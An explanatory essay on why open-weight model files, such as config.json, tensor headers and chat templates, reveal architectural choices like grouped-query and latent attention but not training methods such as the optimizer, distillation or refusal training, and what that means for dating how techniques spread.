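# Why a model's files show its architecture but not its safety training

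## What a model release contains and how adoption of a technique is dated

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on servers that its developer or a host controls, and outsiders can only send it text and read the reply. Hugging Face, a company, hosts the largest public collection of open-weight models. It has over two million, each in its own repository, which is a folder of files with a dated history of changes. Anyone can use these repositories to study how quickly a technique spreads from one developer to the next. The files list some techniques in plain text, such as the kind of attention a model uses, but they have no such entry for whether the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests. That difference could distort any estimate of how fast the two sorts of technique spread. Judging whether it does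 requires knowing what developers release, how they make a model, and what it means to date an adoption.

### The files in a release

Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a typical example. Five files of weights make up nearly all of its 16.4 GB repository. Weights are the numbers the model learned in training. They are stored in named tables called tensors, and each file opens with a header that, according to the format's description on docs.rs, lists every tensor's name, number type, shape and place in the file. The header can also include a free-text note. A tensor's name identifies its job in the network, such as the normalisation step in the first layer, but the numbers inside are unlabelled, and nothing marks which of them changed when the model learned arithmetic or learned to refuse.

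The release also contains a 728-byte configuration file, config.json. Hugging Face's *Loading models* distinguishes an architecture, the skeleton of a model, from a checkpoint, the weights that fit a given skeleton. The company's Transformers library reads the configuration file, builds a network of the right shape with random weights, and then replaces them with the trained ones. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026), which examined the configuration files of 317,133 models, describes the file as mandatory because without it the library cannot work out the number of layers or the size of the vocabulary, and loading fails. Developers therefore have a strong reason to fill it in correctly. Qwen's file has fields for attention and position encoding, but none for training data, refusals or any stage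 of training.

Attention lets a model draw on earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) as it processes the current one. The model computes a query vector q for the current token and a key and a value for each token so far, scores the keys against the query, and mixes the values according to the scores: softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V, where K and V stack the keys and values and d is the length of a key. Attention variants differ in, for example, how many queries share one set of keys and values. The formula doesn't include the order of the tokens, so position encoding supplies it. Qwen3 uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so that the score of a pair depends on the distance between them. A kernel is the low-level program that runs such a computation on a graphics chip, and a better kernel does the same job faster. Hugging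 Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that a user can load a kernel without editing the model's code, so kernels belong to the software around a model at least as much as to the model itself.

The tokenizer files hold the vocabulary and the rules for splitting text into tokens. A generation settings file holds the defaults for how the software picks each next token. For Qwen3-8B, NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct* lists a temperature (how much randomness to allow) of 0.6 and limits that restrict the choice to the most likely tokens.

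The chat template is a short script that turns a conversation into a single string of tokens, with markers for who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes two models built from the same Mistral-7B base that use different markers, and either would perform much worse with the wrong ones. Qwen3's template is in a file called tokenizer_config.json. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* explains that this template inserts an empty block of reasoning before the answer when a user turns off the model's step-by-step "thinking".

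The model card is the repository's README. In *Model Cards*, Hugging Face asks developers to use it to describe a model's intended uses, limitations, training parameters and data. Safety training would naturally be described there too, but developers can publish a model without a card, according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*. Developers also often leave entries blank. Ajibode and colleagues found that more than half of the entries for licence and for method of reuse were empty.

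Some repositories also contain modelling code, the program that defines what each layer computes. Developers need to supply it when the Transformers library does not include their architecture. Qwen3-8B's repository has no such file because the library includes its architecture.

### How developers make a model

Developers first choose the text used to train the weights. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that labelled over 30 trillion tokens by educational value, field, domain and safety to help filter and mix the data. In pretraining, the model then learns to predict the next token. Qwen3 trained on over 30 trillion tokens of general text, then about 5 trillion with more science, code and reasoning, then hundreds of billions in long documents. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar sequence for the Allen Institute for AI's model: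 up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then 100 billion chosen to strengthen particular skills, then 50 or 100 billion for long context. The result is a base model, which continues text but has had no dedicated training in following instructions or refusing requests.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines its usual parts. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with good responses. Direct preference optimization trains it on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets the model attempt problems and rewards answers that pass a rule-based check. Olmo 3's training follows that order, but developers also repeat stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the recipe of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on the model's own best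 outputs, and reinforcement learning again.

Post-training for the largest Qwen3 models had four stages: fine-tuning on long worked solutions, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, fine-tuning to combine thinking and non-thinking modes, and general reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. The reasoning stage used only 3,995 problems and, in 170 steps, raised the flagship's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 70.1 to 85.1. The models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B, instead learned both modes from the flagships' outputs, according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026). Qwen3-8B's 728-byte configuration file does not record which training method the developers used.

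| Step in making the flagship Qwen3 models | Change outside the weights |
|---|---|
| Choosing the architecture | Most of config.json |
| Selecting and filtering data | None |
| General and reasoning pretraining | None |
| Long-context pretraining | RoPE base in config.json, from 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | None |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | None |
| Fine-tuning to combine the two modes | Chat template |
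| General reinforcement learning | None |
| Preparing the release | Generation settings, model card |

The table counts only changes that a user's software needs in order to run the model as the developers intended. The developers can describe any of the steps in the model card.

Qwen also publishes the base version of the 8B model, so its files can be compared with those of the post-trained version. The five weight files have the same listed sizes in both, which is consistent with post-training changing the numbers in the weight tables but not their dimensions. The configuration files differ in length by one byte. From the base version to the post-trained one, the generation settings grew from 138 to 239 bytes and the README from 2.94 to 16.7 kB. One tokenizer file grew from 7.03 to 11.4 MB, but the separate vocabulary list stayed the same size, so formatting seems a more likely cause than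 training. The file that holds the chat template is almost as large in the base repository (9.68 kB) as in the post-trained one (9.73 kB), which suggests that the base model also comes with a template. If so, a chat template is weak evidence that a model was trained to chat.

### Refusal training, adversarial training and data filtering

Refusal training uses examples or rewards to teach a model to decline harmful requests. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the training mix for Olmo 3, in which CoCoNot, a dataset about when a model should decline, supplies 10,957 of some 2.1 million fine-tuning examples (roughly 0.5%) and 2,203 of about 150,000 preference pairs (roughly 1.5%). These examples go through the same procedure as those for mathematics or chat and update the same tensors. Refusal training of this sort therefore differs only in its data and adds no separate component that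 a file could describe.

In adversarial training, developers look for inputs or internal disturbances that make a model fail, and train it to resist them. For example, a model might decline a dangerous request in plain words but comply when the same request is written as dialogue for a play. The developers collect such disguised requests, train the model to decline them, and search again for disguises that still work. They can also disturb the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a text, and train it to behave well despite the disturbance. Adversarial training differs from ordinary refusal training because it includes this search for failures, but both produce weights of the same shape.

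A developer can keep a model from learning how to culture a dangerous pathogen by filtering out the documents that explain it before pretraining starts. The Qwen Team's section on pretraining data describes safety labels that would allow this kind of filtering, but it gives no threshold and no count of documents removed on safety grounds, so it doesn't show how the team used the labels.

### Four ways of knowing that a developer used a technique

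A declaration is a field or line of code that explicitly records a design choice, like the RoPE base in config.json. It is reliable because the software uses the value, so a false one would usually break the model or spoil its output. A developer could also write "adversarially trained" into the free-text note in the weights file. The software would ignore the note and the model would run the same even if it were false, so the note is only as trustworthy as a sentence in a model card.

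That sentence would be a developer's statement. Statements cover far more than declarations can, including everything above about Qwen3's 3,995 problems and four stages. But a reader has to rely on the developer to be candid and thorough, and can't tell whether a developer who doesn't mention a technique skipped it or just didn't report it.

A statistical trace is an unlabelled but measurable effect of training on a model's weights or activations. A researcher has to infer its cause, which is easier with a version of the model from before the training in question. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares pretrained models with their final versions. For OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus, it can follow the change stage by stage because the developers released intermediate checkpoints. Few releases include these, and Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen3-32B does not even have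 a public base model.

Behaviour is what the model does when someone uses it. It is the only one of these kinds of evidence available to every user of a closed model, but it reveals little about its causes. A model that fails to explain a dangerous procedure may have been trained to refuse, may be following an instruction the host added before the conversation, or may never have been trained on the relevant documents.

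### Dating an adoption

Adoption lag is the time from a technique's publication to its use in a given model or share of models. If a technique appeared at time t₀ and model i adopted it at tᵢ, the lag for that model is tᵢ − t₀. Researchers can summarise many such lags in three usual ways:

- The lag to the first known adopter is the smallest tᵢ minus t₀.
- The time to a given share is the first date on which adopters make up, say, a fifth of all models, minus t₀.
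- The average lag among known adopters is the sum of their lags divided by their number.

In a hypothetical example, a technique dates from January 2023 and ten developers each have one current model. Four developers are known to have adopted the technique, after 6, 12, 18 and 36 months. The first-adopter lag is 6 months, the time until a fifth of the models use the technique is 12 months, and the average lag is 18 months. The time until half of the models use it has no value yet. The average can still be calculated because it leaves out the six developers with no known adoption. If some of those six adopted the technique unnoticed, that matters a great deal for comparisons.

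Each calculation also needs dates, and repositories supply some. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) analysed over 200,000 commits (dated sets of changes) across more than 50,000 models on Hugging Face, including changes to configuration files, tokenizers and READMEs. Qwen3-8B's configuration file was uploaded with the whole folder, while the last README update came about a month after that upload and the licence file about three months after it. An upload date is only the latest possible date of adoption, since the training came first. If a technique isn't declared in the files, the available date may be that of a technical report, which can come out months after the model.

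The average adoption lag also depends on whether we count models or developers. Direct preference optimization dates from 2023. The Allen Institute used it in OLMo 2, which has a November 2024 date in its file name, and again in Olmo 3 a year later. Counting every model adds Olmo 3's longer lag and raises the average, even though the institute had already adopted the method for OLMo 2. Counting only each developer's first use avoids this.

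### The claim in its strong form

The strongest version of the claim is that a model's files show its architecture but not its safety training, so any measurement of adoption will make capability techniques appear to spread faster than safety techniques. The claim is appealing because an observer can record a new attention variant on the day a developer uploads the model, but can count refusal training only if the developer writes about it or a researcher detects it.

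The claim makes three assumptions, and each can be wrong while the others are right. The first is that the files reveal the techniques that make models more capable, but config.json has no field for the reinforcement learning that raised Qwen3's mathematics score by 15 points. The second is that safety training leaves nothing an outsider can find in documents, weights or behaviour. The third is that missing some adopters always lengthens the measured lag, whichever of the three calculations a researcher uses.

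## Reading attention, position encoding and kernels from files and code

Attention is the clearest example of files revealing what makes a model capable, because software cannot load a model without knowing how its attention is laid out, and a wrong entry can stop the model from loading. Position encoding is a weaker example, since a wrong entry may only make the output worse. Kernels are hardly an example at all, because a wrong entry may make no difference.

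### How software uses the configuration file

When a user loads Qwen3-8B with the Transformers library, the library opens config.json and reads the model_type field, whose value, "qwen3", selects the code that defines the network. According to Qwen's model card, versions before 4.51.0 stop here with an error because they have no code under that name. Newer versions build the empty network from the other fields before opening the weight files. Ajibode and colleagues report that an inconsistent configuration file often makes this step fail.

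Other programs depend on the same fields. vLLM, which serves models to many users at once, has its own code for DeepSeek's models, *deepseek_v2*. That code takes the head counts and rotary parameters from the configuration, and uses the head counts to size the attention layer. A developer who published a wrong head count would probably hear about it quickly from users of several programs.

Ten of the 26 fields in the file that Qwen published matter here:

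| Field | Value | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| hidden_size | 4,096 | How many numbers represent a token between layers |
| num_hidden_layers | 36 | Number of layers |
| num_attention_heads | 32 | Query heads in each layer |
| num_key_value_heads | 8 | Key-value heads in each layer |
| head_dim | 128 | Length of each query, key and value |
| rope_theta | 1,000,000 | Base of the rotary position encoding |
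| rope_scaling | null | Stretching of the rotary encoding for longer texts (off) |
| max_position_embeddings | 40,960 | Number of token positions the software prepares for |
| use_sliding_window | false | Limit on how far back a layer looks (off) |
| torch_dtype | bfloat16 | Number format (two bytes per number) |

### Head counts and tensor shapes

An attention layer consists of several heads, which each perform the attention calculation in parallel. In multi-head attention, the original design, every query head has its own keys and values. While a model writes, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory (the key-value cache), so developers looked for ways to store fewer of them. In multi-query attention, all the query heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. In grouped-query attention, each group of query heads shares a set. Qwen3-8B, for example, has 32 query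 heads and 8 key-value heads, so four query heads share each set. The head counts in a model's file show which design it uses. According to the comments in Hugging Face's *configuration_deepseek*, equal numbers of query and key-value heads mean multi-head attention, a single key-value head means multi-query attention, and anything in between means grouped-query attention.

Anyone can check these counts against the matrix shapes listed in the headers of the weight files, without reading the weights themselves. In Qwen3-8B, the matrix that produces the queries should have 32 × 128 = 4,096 rows, and the matrices for keys and values should have 8 × 128 = 1,024 rows each. All three should have 4,096 columns, one for each number in a token's representation. If the configuration file gave 32 key-value heads by mistake, the library would build key matrices with 4,096 rows, the stored ones would not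 fit, and loading would stop.

This check tests only the product of head count and head size. Sixteen query heads and four key-value heads of 256 numbers each would need matrices of the same shape. But Qwen3 also rescales each query and key before comparing them, a technique known as QK-Norm, using a learned vector as long as one head. That vector has 128 entries, so the head size must be 128. The configuration file, config.json, has no field for QK-Norm, but it is easy to find in the code that "qwen3" selects or in the tensor names.

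A user reported on the page for *Kimi-K3*, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, that the released weights would not load. In each of 69 layers, the code expected a tensor with 96 entries, one per head, but the weight files contained 128. An earlier proposal was to change the model's tensor to 128 entries. The user found that the last 32 entries were exactly zero in all 69 layers, which suggests that whoever exported the weights had padded the tensor. Another user pointed out that 96 heads of size 128 and 128 heads of size 96 give the same product, so several other tensors would fit either reading, but one with 96 rows would fit only 96 heads. vLLM's code already cut off the padding, so the same weights loaded there. The error message showed that the code and the weights did not match, but users had to inspect the tensors to find that the code's count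 of 96 heads was right.

A wrong number of layers is less conspicuous because the model usually still loads. If a file specifies 40 layers and the weights cover only 36, Transformers normally issues a warning and leaves random numbers in the other four. Anyone who then runs the model will see that it writes nonsense. One third-party specification page for Qwen's 8B model wrongly lists 40 layers and 64 query heads, but no software builds a network from that page, so nothing fails that would prompt someone to correct it.

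The fields that fix the tensor shapes also give the size of the key-value cache. Each token takes up 2 × key-value heads × head size × layers × bytes per number, where the 2 counts one key and one value. For Qwen3-8B this is 2 × 8 × 128 × 36 × 2 = 147,456 bytes, or 144 KiB. The cache for a text of 32,768 tokens therefore takes up 4.5 GiB. It would take up 18 GiB with 32 key-value heads and about 0.6 GiB with one.

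### Latent attention, sliding windows and compressed caches

DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of the reasoning model R1, has 128 query heads and 128 key-value heads, so the rule above would classify it as multi-head attention. But SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists another field from its configuration file, kv_lora_rank, with the value 512. This field belongs to multi-head latent attention. For each token, a layer computes one vector of 512 numbers, the latent, and learned matrices expand it into separate keys and values for all 128 heads. Rotating the keys for position would interfere with this compression, so the layer also computes a separate key of 64 numbers that encodes the position and that all the heads share. Only the latent and the positional key go into the cache:

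61 layers × (512 + 64) numbers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes, or 68.6 KiB per token.

The formula for ordinary attention, with 128 key-value heads of size 128, gives 3,904 KiB, about 57 times the correct figure. The field num_key_value_heads correctly describes the calculation, because each query head gets its own keys and values once the latent has been expanded, but it doesn't determine how much memory is needed. Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2 has only 64 heads, according to a copy of its file on Hugging Face, but it needs the same 68.6 KiB because it has the same latent size and number of layers (61).

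SemiAnalysis also notes that R1-0528's model card does not name the attention mechanism. Readers can identify it from the configuration file instead.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b saves memory with a sliding window, which limits some layers to the most recent tokens. In OneThingAI's mirror of the configuration file, a list called layer_types alternates between "sliding_attention" and "full_attention", and the head size is 64. The file of a derivative model on Hugging Face gives a window of 128 tokens, 24 layers, 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads, and NVIDIA's *GPT OSS* lists the same numbers of layers and heads. The ordinary formula gives a cache of 48 KiB per token. But half the layers keep only the last 128 tokens, so beyond that the cache grows by only 24 KiB per token. At the model's limit of 131,072 tokens, it takes up about 3 GiB instead of the 6 GiB the formula predicts.

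Neither the rule nor the formula works for DeepSeek's V4 models, released in April 2026. The configuration class that NVIDIA provides for V4 has one key-value head of size 512 and 43 layers. From these values, the rule and formula would give multi-query attention with a cache of 86 KiB per token. But Lockwood explains in *DeepSeek V4 Pro* that in the larger model of the series, one stored entry serves as both key and value, so the factor of 2 is wrong. The layers also merge the entries of 4 or 128 tokens into one. A code change on SemanticDiff shows that Transformers dropped kv_lora_rank, the field that identified latent attention in R1, from the V4 configuration. A program that recognised latent attention by this field would therefore miss V4, although V4's attention descends from the earlier design.

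### Position encoding

The weights are less useful for checking position encoding. Rotary encoding treats the 128 numbers in a Qwen3 query or key as 64 pairs. For a token at position m, it rotates pair i (counting from 0 to 63) by m × θ^(−2i/128) radians, where θ is the base from the field rope_theta. Software computes these angles when it runs the model, so there is no learned tensor to compare them with. Older models such as GPT-2 instead learned a separate vector for each position, so a wrong number of positions in the configuration file would not match the size of the stored table.

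A wrong base causes no such clash. EasyDeL, another library that can run Qwen3 models, has a default base of 10,000, which Qwen3-8B's own file replaces with 1,000,000. If that field were missing, every tensor would still fit and the model would load without an error. Pair 0 would still turn by one radian per token, but pair 32 would turn by a hundredth of a radian instead of a thousandth. For a key 300 tokens back, the difference in pair 32's angle would be 3 radians, almost half a turn, instead of the 0.3 radians used in training. The model's attention scores for distant tokens would be off, and its output would presumably get worse as the text grew longer.

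A field can go missing in this way because it has moved. A Qwen3-type file on Hugging Face, written by Transformers 5.3.0, stores the base inside a group named rope_parameters. A program that looks only for the old top-level field will not find the base and may use a default instead.

The declaration is therefore the main evidence for the rotary base. Anyone with the weights could also run the model on long documents with several candidate bases and see which one gives the best next-token predictions, but this takes computing time and some judgement, whereas checking a head count only requires reading a header. The same applies to sliding windows. The sliding and full layers of gpt-oss-20b have attention matrices of the same shape, so the weights would load even if the list of layer types were wrong.

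### Kernels

A kernel such as FlashAttention changes how a chip computes attention but not the function it computes. A simple program computes the scores between all pairs of tokens, about a billion per head for 32,768 tokens, and writes them to memory before applying the softmax and multiplying by the values. FlashAttention processes the keys and values in blocks. For each query, it keeps a running maximum of the scores, a running sum of their exponentials and a running weighted total of the values, and it rescales the sum and the total whenever a new block contains a higher score. At the end, it divides the total by the sum to get softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V, apart from small rounding differences, without writing the full table of scores to memory.

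Weights trained with FlashAttention work with any other correct attention kernel, so you can load them without knowing which kernel the developer used. None of the 26 fields in Qwen3-8B's config file names a kernel. A developer could add a field that does, but it would be no more trustworthy than a free-text note in a weights file.

The person running the model often chooses the kernel or leaves the choice to the software. Hugging Face's *Qwen3* documentation tags the model with SDPA, a PyTorch function that can pick a kernel to suit the hardware. The tag describes what the Transformers library supports, so it isn't evidence of what Qwen used in training. In vLLM's instructions for serving DeepSeek V4, the command that starts the server also sets the cache's number format, which affects the memory calculation. The 144 KiB for Qwen3-8B assumes two bytes per number, so a one-byte format would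 need about half as much.

Code sometimes names a kernel directly. The Kimi K3 user argued for 96 entries partly because the specialised kernels for that model's attention read the head count from another tensor and would get 96. Kernels can also affect a configuration file indirectly. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* describes a miniature version of the model for testing software, with 17 layers instead of 93 and 8 heads instead of 96. Its latent size stays at 512 because one of vLLM's kernels requires that number. But a reader couldn't infer the kernel from the 512, since DeepSeek's R1 has the same latent size.

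Observers can use a model's files to date the spread of grouped-query attention, but not of FlashAttention. They can find out when a serving library began to support a kernel, but to learn when a developer began to train with it, they need the developer's training code or a statement from the developer. Although kernels are an efficiency technique, their use in training is no easier to see from the files than refusal training.

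### Where a literal reading goes wrong

Even an accurate file can mislead someone who searches it for keywords. Qwen3-8B's file has three fields about sliding windows, although all 36 of its layers use full attention. One field is null, one is false, and the third, max_window_layers, is 36, which has no effect while the window is off. Someone who searched for "sliding_window" would wrongly count the model as using sliding-window attention.

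Developers also reuse each other's configuration fields. The file list in Hugging Face's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905* shows that Moonshot's repository for Kimi K2 includes a file named configuration_deepseek.py. Kimi K2's configuration therefore has DeepSeek's field for multi-token prediction, a technique in which extra layers learn to predict further ahead than the next token. The field is set to 1 in R1 and 0 in Kimi K2, and only this value shows that Moonshot released the model without those layers.

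A field missing from a configuration file can still affect how the model is built, because the software fills in a default. In *configuration_deepseek*, the number of key-value heads defaults to the number of query heads, so leaving it out specifies multi-head attention. Other defaults are taken from a different model in the same series. The code in Hugging Face's *modeling_gpt_oss.py* defaults to 36 layers, which is right for the larger gpt-oss model but wrong for the 20b version, which has 24. To interpret a missing field, a reader has to know which code, and which version of it, the developer had in mind.

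Readers are more likely to overinterpret the stated context length than any other field. Qwen3-8B's file gives 40,960 positions, while Qwen's model card gives 32,768 tokens "natively" and 131,072 with YaRN, a method that adjusts the rotary angles so that a model can handle texts longer than those it trained on. The published file sets rope_scaling to null, so users who want the longer limit have to switch YaRN on themselves. For R1, a compressed copy on Hugging Face gives 163,840 positions, while DeepSeek's card for V3, which has the same architecture, gives a context length of 128K.

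In other files the long limit is the product of a shorter one and a stretching factor. The gpt-oss-20b derivative has 4,096 original positions and a factor of 32, which makes 131,072. A Hugging Face copy of the file for V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, has 65,536 original positions and a factor of 16, which makes 1,048,576. These numbers set how many positions the software prepares for. Only tests can show how well the model uses information from the far end of such a long text.

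### An architecture gallery in late 2026

Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* is a public catalogue of this kind of reading. By late November 2026, it described dozens of models from that year, including one dated 23 November. Each card gives a date, the attention type, the mix of layers and usually the cache per token. The gallery links to implementations, and readers can download its data and submit corrections. In *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, an earlier comparison of OpenAI's models, Raschka says he spent several days reading the code and technical reports, so his method goes beyond reading config.json.

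Readers can recompute many of his figures. His card for MiMo-V2.5, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, lists 39 sliding-window layers with 8 key-value heads and 9 full-attention layers with 4. Keys have 192 numbers and values 128, so the usual factor of 2 × head size becomes 192 + 128:

- The sliding-window layers need 39 × 8 × 320 × 2 bytes, or 195 KiB.
- The full-attention layers need 9 × 4 × 320 × 2 bytes, or 22.5 KiB.

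The total is 217.5 KiB, which matches the card. The sliding-window layers stop growing after 128 tokens, so only the 22.5 KiB continues to add up. The card for DeepSeek's V4-Flash lists 6.72 KiB, which includes only the part that grows. On long texts, V4-Flash's advantage is therefore a little over 3 times (22.5 against 6.72), not the roughly 32 times implied by comparing 217.5 with 6.72.

The gallery also shows changes that developers make after pretraining if they alter the architecture. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3 and converting its 24 latent-attention layers to DeepSeek Sparse Attention. In this design, a small added component called the indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens, and the layer ignores the rest. The cache grew from 27 to 33 KiB per token, which matches the space that one extra index key of 128 numbers in each of the 24 layers would need. Sparse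 attention and FlashAttention both improve efficiency, but sparse attention changes the model's output and needs its own weights, so a release has to include it.

Several designs from 2026 run the same layers more than once. GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 78 distinct layers and runs 28 of them twice, for a total of 106 steps per token. The weights need to contain each layer only once, so a reader who counted layers there would miss the second pass. The weights may still show signs of it, because GLM-5.4 has a separate gate for each pass, which controls how much that pass changes a token's representation. To learn exactly which layers run twice and in what order, a reader needs a setting, the code or a statement from the developer. A simple count of layers can also mislead. Raschka notes that the configuration of one Zyphra model lists 80 entries, which correspond to 40 pairs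 of an attention step and a feed-forward step.

Raschka notes on his gallery cards where sources disagree or information is missing. The card for one hybrid model from October lists the context length as "1M reported; 262,144 in config". Domyn Edge trained on sequences of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but its developer recommends 262,144. For GLM-5.4, he estimated the cache from the dimensions of the earlier GLM-5 and listed the licence as not announced. A card can therefore be based on a configuration file, a developer's announcement or Raschka's own estimate, which are not equally reliable.

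Dates in the gallery need a similar check. The card for a model that Nous Research released on 6 November 2026 lists 48 layers of Gated DeltaNet, a substitute for ordinary attention that keeps a fixed-size memory. Nous made the model by fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B and kept its architecture. Anyone counting cards would record a new adoption in November, although Qwen's developers had chosen the technique for the earlier model.

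## Capability methods the files omit and safety methods they show

Raschka's gallery would list the same architecture for the Nous Research model whether fine-tuning had taught it to write better code or to refuse more requests. This suggests that a model's files show techniques that change its structure but not those that change its training, and that whether a technique serves capability or safety matters little. If so, the files should omit some capability methods and show some safety measures.

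### The optimizer behind Kimi K2

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors on a batch of training text into changes to its weights. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with MuonClip, its own version of an optimizer called Muon. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's error never spiked during pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) cites estimates that Muon is about twice as compute-efficient as Adam, the usual choice, so Muon counts as a capability method.

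At each step, the training software computes a gradient G for every weight matrix W, which shows how the error would respond to small changes in W. Adam scales each entry of the averaged gradient separately. Muon works on the matrix as a whole. It keeps a running sum M of past gradients, factors it into UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of each direction in M, and then drops the strengths so that every direction gets a step of the same size:

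M_t = βM_{t−1} + G_t

W_{t+1} = W_t − ηU_tV_tᵀ

Here β sets how much of the past carries over and η is the learning rate. The finished matrix is the starting matrix minus the sum of all the steps. A release normally contains only the finished matrix. Many different series of steps could produce the same matrix, so it doesn't identify the rule that was used. Developers usually leave out M because the software needs it only to continue training. The finished matrix also doesn't show the learning-rate schedule, which changes η during training.

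The files also omit MuonClip's extra operation, which limits attention scores because very large ones can destabilise training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* describes how the software finds the largest score after each training step and computes a factor c = min(t / largest score, 1), where t is a threshold. It then multiplies the query weights by c^α and the key weights by c^(1−α), which multiplies every score by c. With a threshold of 100, a largest score of 125 and α = ½, c would be 0.8 and both sets of weights would shrink by about 11%. The rescaled tensors keep their names, shapes and number type.

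A user's copy of one Kimi K2 configuration file on Hugging Face has more than 90 fields. They include the number of experts (384 small sub-networks, of which 8 run for each token) and the 8-bit format of the stored weights. The file has no field for the optimizer, the learning rate, the training data or reinforcement learning. A few fields do concern training, such as aux_loss_alpha, which sets the weight of a penalty that applies only during training. But a wrong value there would do no harm to anyone running the model, and Moonshot may have inherited this field with DeepSeek's configuration code. The finetuning_task field is null, although this is the post-trained version of the model.

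Outsiders know about the MuonClip optimizer because Moonshot disclosed it. NVIDIA's *moonshotai kimi k2 instruct* lists it among Kimi K2's key features. According to the European Open Source AI Index, Moonshot's code repository covers the optimizer but not the entire training pipeline.

Muon does leave a statistical trace. Qu and colleagues pretrained two models of 561 million parameters on about 11 billion tokens each, one with Muon and one with Adam. The Muon model's attention matrices had a notably higher stable rank, meaning their strength was less concentrated in a single direction. Stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths of a matrix's directions divided by the largest squared strength, so it is 1 if all the strength is in one direction and higher if it is spread out.

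Their analysis of a simple linear problem helps explain why. Suppose a model needs two weights that satisfy 3w₁ + 4w₂ = 175. According to their theorems, a simplified form of Adam that starts from zero ends at (25, 25), the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. Muon ends at (21, 28), which is proportional to the inputs 3 and 4. Both solutions satisfy the equation, and someone who saw only 21 and 28 would have to know the inputs to recognise Muon's pattern. Someone inspecting a real model has neither the full training data nor an otherwise identical model trained with the other optimizer.

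Further training offers another clue. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned both models with both optimizers and measured perplexity (how badly a model predicts text) relative to its value before fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuned with | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Adam | 0.739 | 0.710 |

Lower scores are better, so each model did best with the optimizer it started with. An observer could try both optimizers on an unfamiliar model and guess from the scores which one it started with. But the scores differ by only about 1 to 3%, and a poorly chosen learning rate could easily hide that difference.

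### Data, distillation and reinforcement learning

The data mixture affects the weights only through the gradients, so, like the optimizer, it leaves no label in them. Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also leave no label. Qwen3-8B was trained with distillation. Kimi K2's post-training combined synthetic data on tool use with reinforcement learning, according to Bai and colleagues.

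The capability methods that a model's files omit can account for much of the difference between one model and the next. Moonshot AI says Kimi K3 has roughly 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, and attributes this to several architectural changes and "refined training and data recipes". The release specifies the architecture but not the recipes. A miniature of K3 made for testing software keeps the same layout, down to the pattern of three layers of one attention type followed by one of another, but its weights are random, so it can't write a sentence. A survey based only on configuration files would still record it as using the same attention techniques as K3.

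### Safety measures that anyone can see

A guard model is a separate model that classifies prompts or replies as safe or unsafe, so that a host can block the unsafe ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) names three: Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard. A guard model released as open weights has its own files and upload date, so an observer can date its publication as precisely as that of a new attention variant. Anyone can also easily check the label "guard model" by giving the model harmful and harmless text and seeing how it classifies each.

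Publishing a guard model does not show that anyone runs it. The main model works without the guard, and its configuration file doesn't have to mention one. A company might download Qwen3-8B and never install Qwen3Guard, or it might use a private filter. Download counts don't prove deployment either, since people also download guard models for research. A guard model is also poor evidence of how its developer trained the main model. A developer could publish one because the main model refuses too little, or as an extra layer on top of thorough refusal training.

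Safety text in a chat template would also be visible. A template could open every conversation with an instruction to decline requests for help with weapons. The file would show that the software sends this instruction by default, but not that the developer trained the model to obey it or that a host kept it. The instruction's absence would be even less informative, because a model that has learned to refuse may not need it.

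Kimi K2's repository has a 52-line template file, but Kimi K3 formats conversations in its tokenizer's Python code. A Hugging Face user found that a proposed replacement for K3's tokenizer broke the chat function because it came without a template. A survey that searched only template files would therefore miss any safety text in K3's formatting code.

A watermark is a hidden signal that lets a detector recognise a model's output. In one common design, the software uses the preceding tokens to select part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from it. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 50 would fall in the selected part by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ¼ × ¾), or about 6. A count of 90 would be more than six standard deviations above 50, which would be strong evidence that the text was watermarked.

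A reader can find the size of the selected part and the strength of the preference in the settings of the generation code. These settings show the software's default behavior, but a user can generate text without them. The generation settings file in a copy of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face is 53 bytes, which leaves room for one or two short settings. A host could still add a watermark on its own servers.

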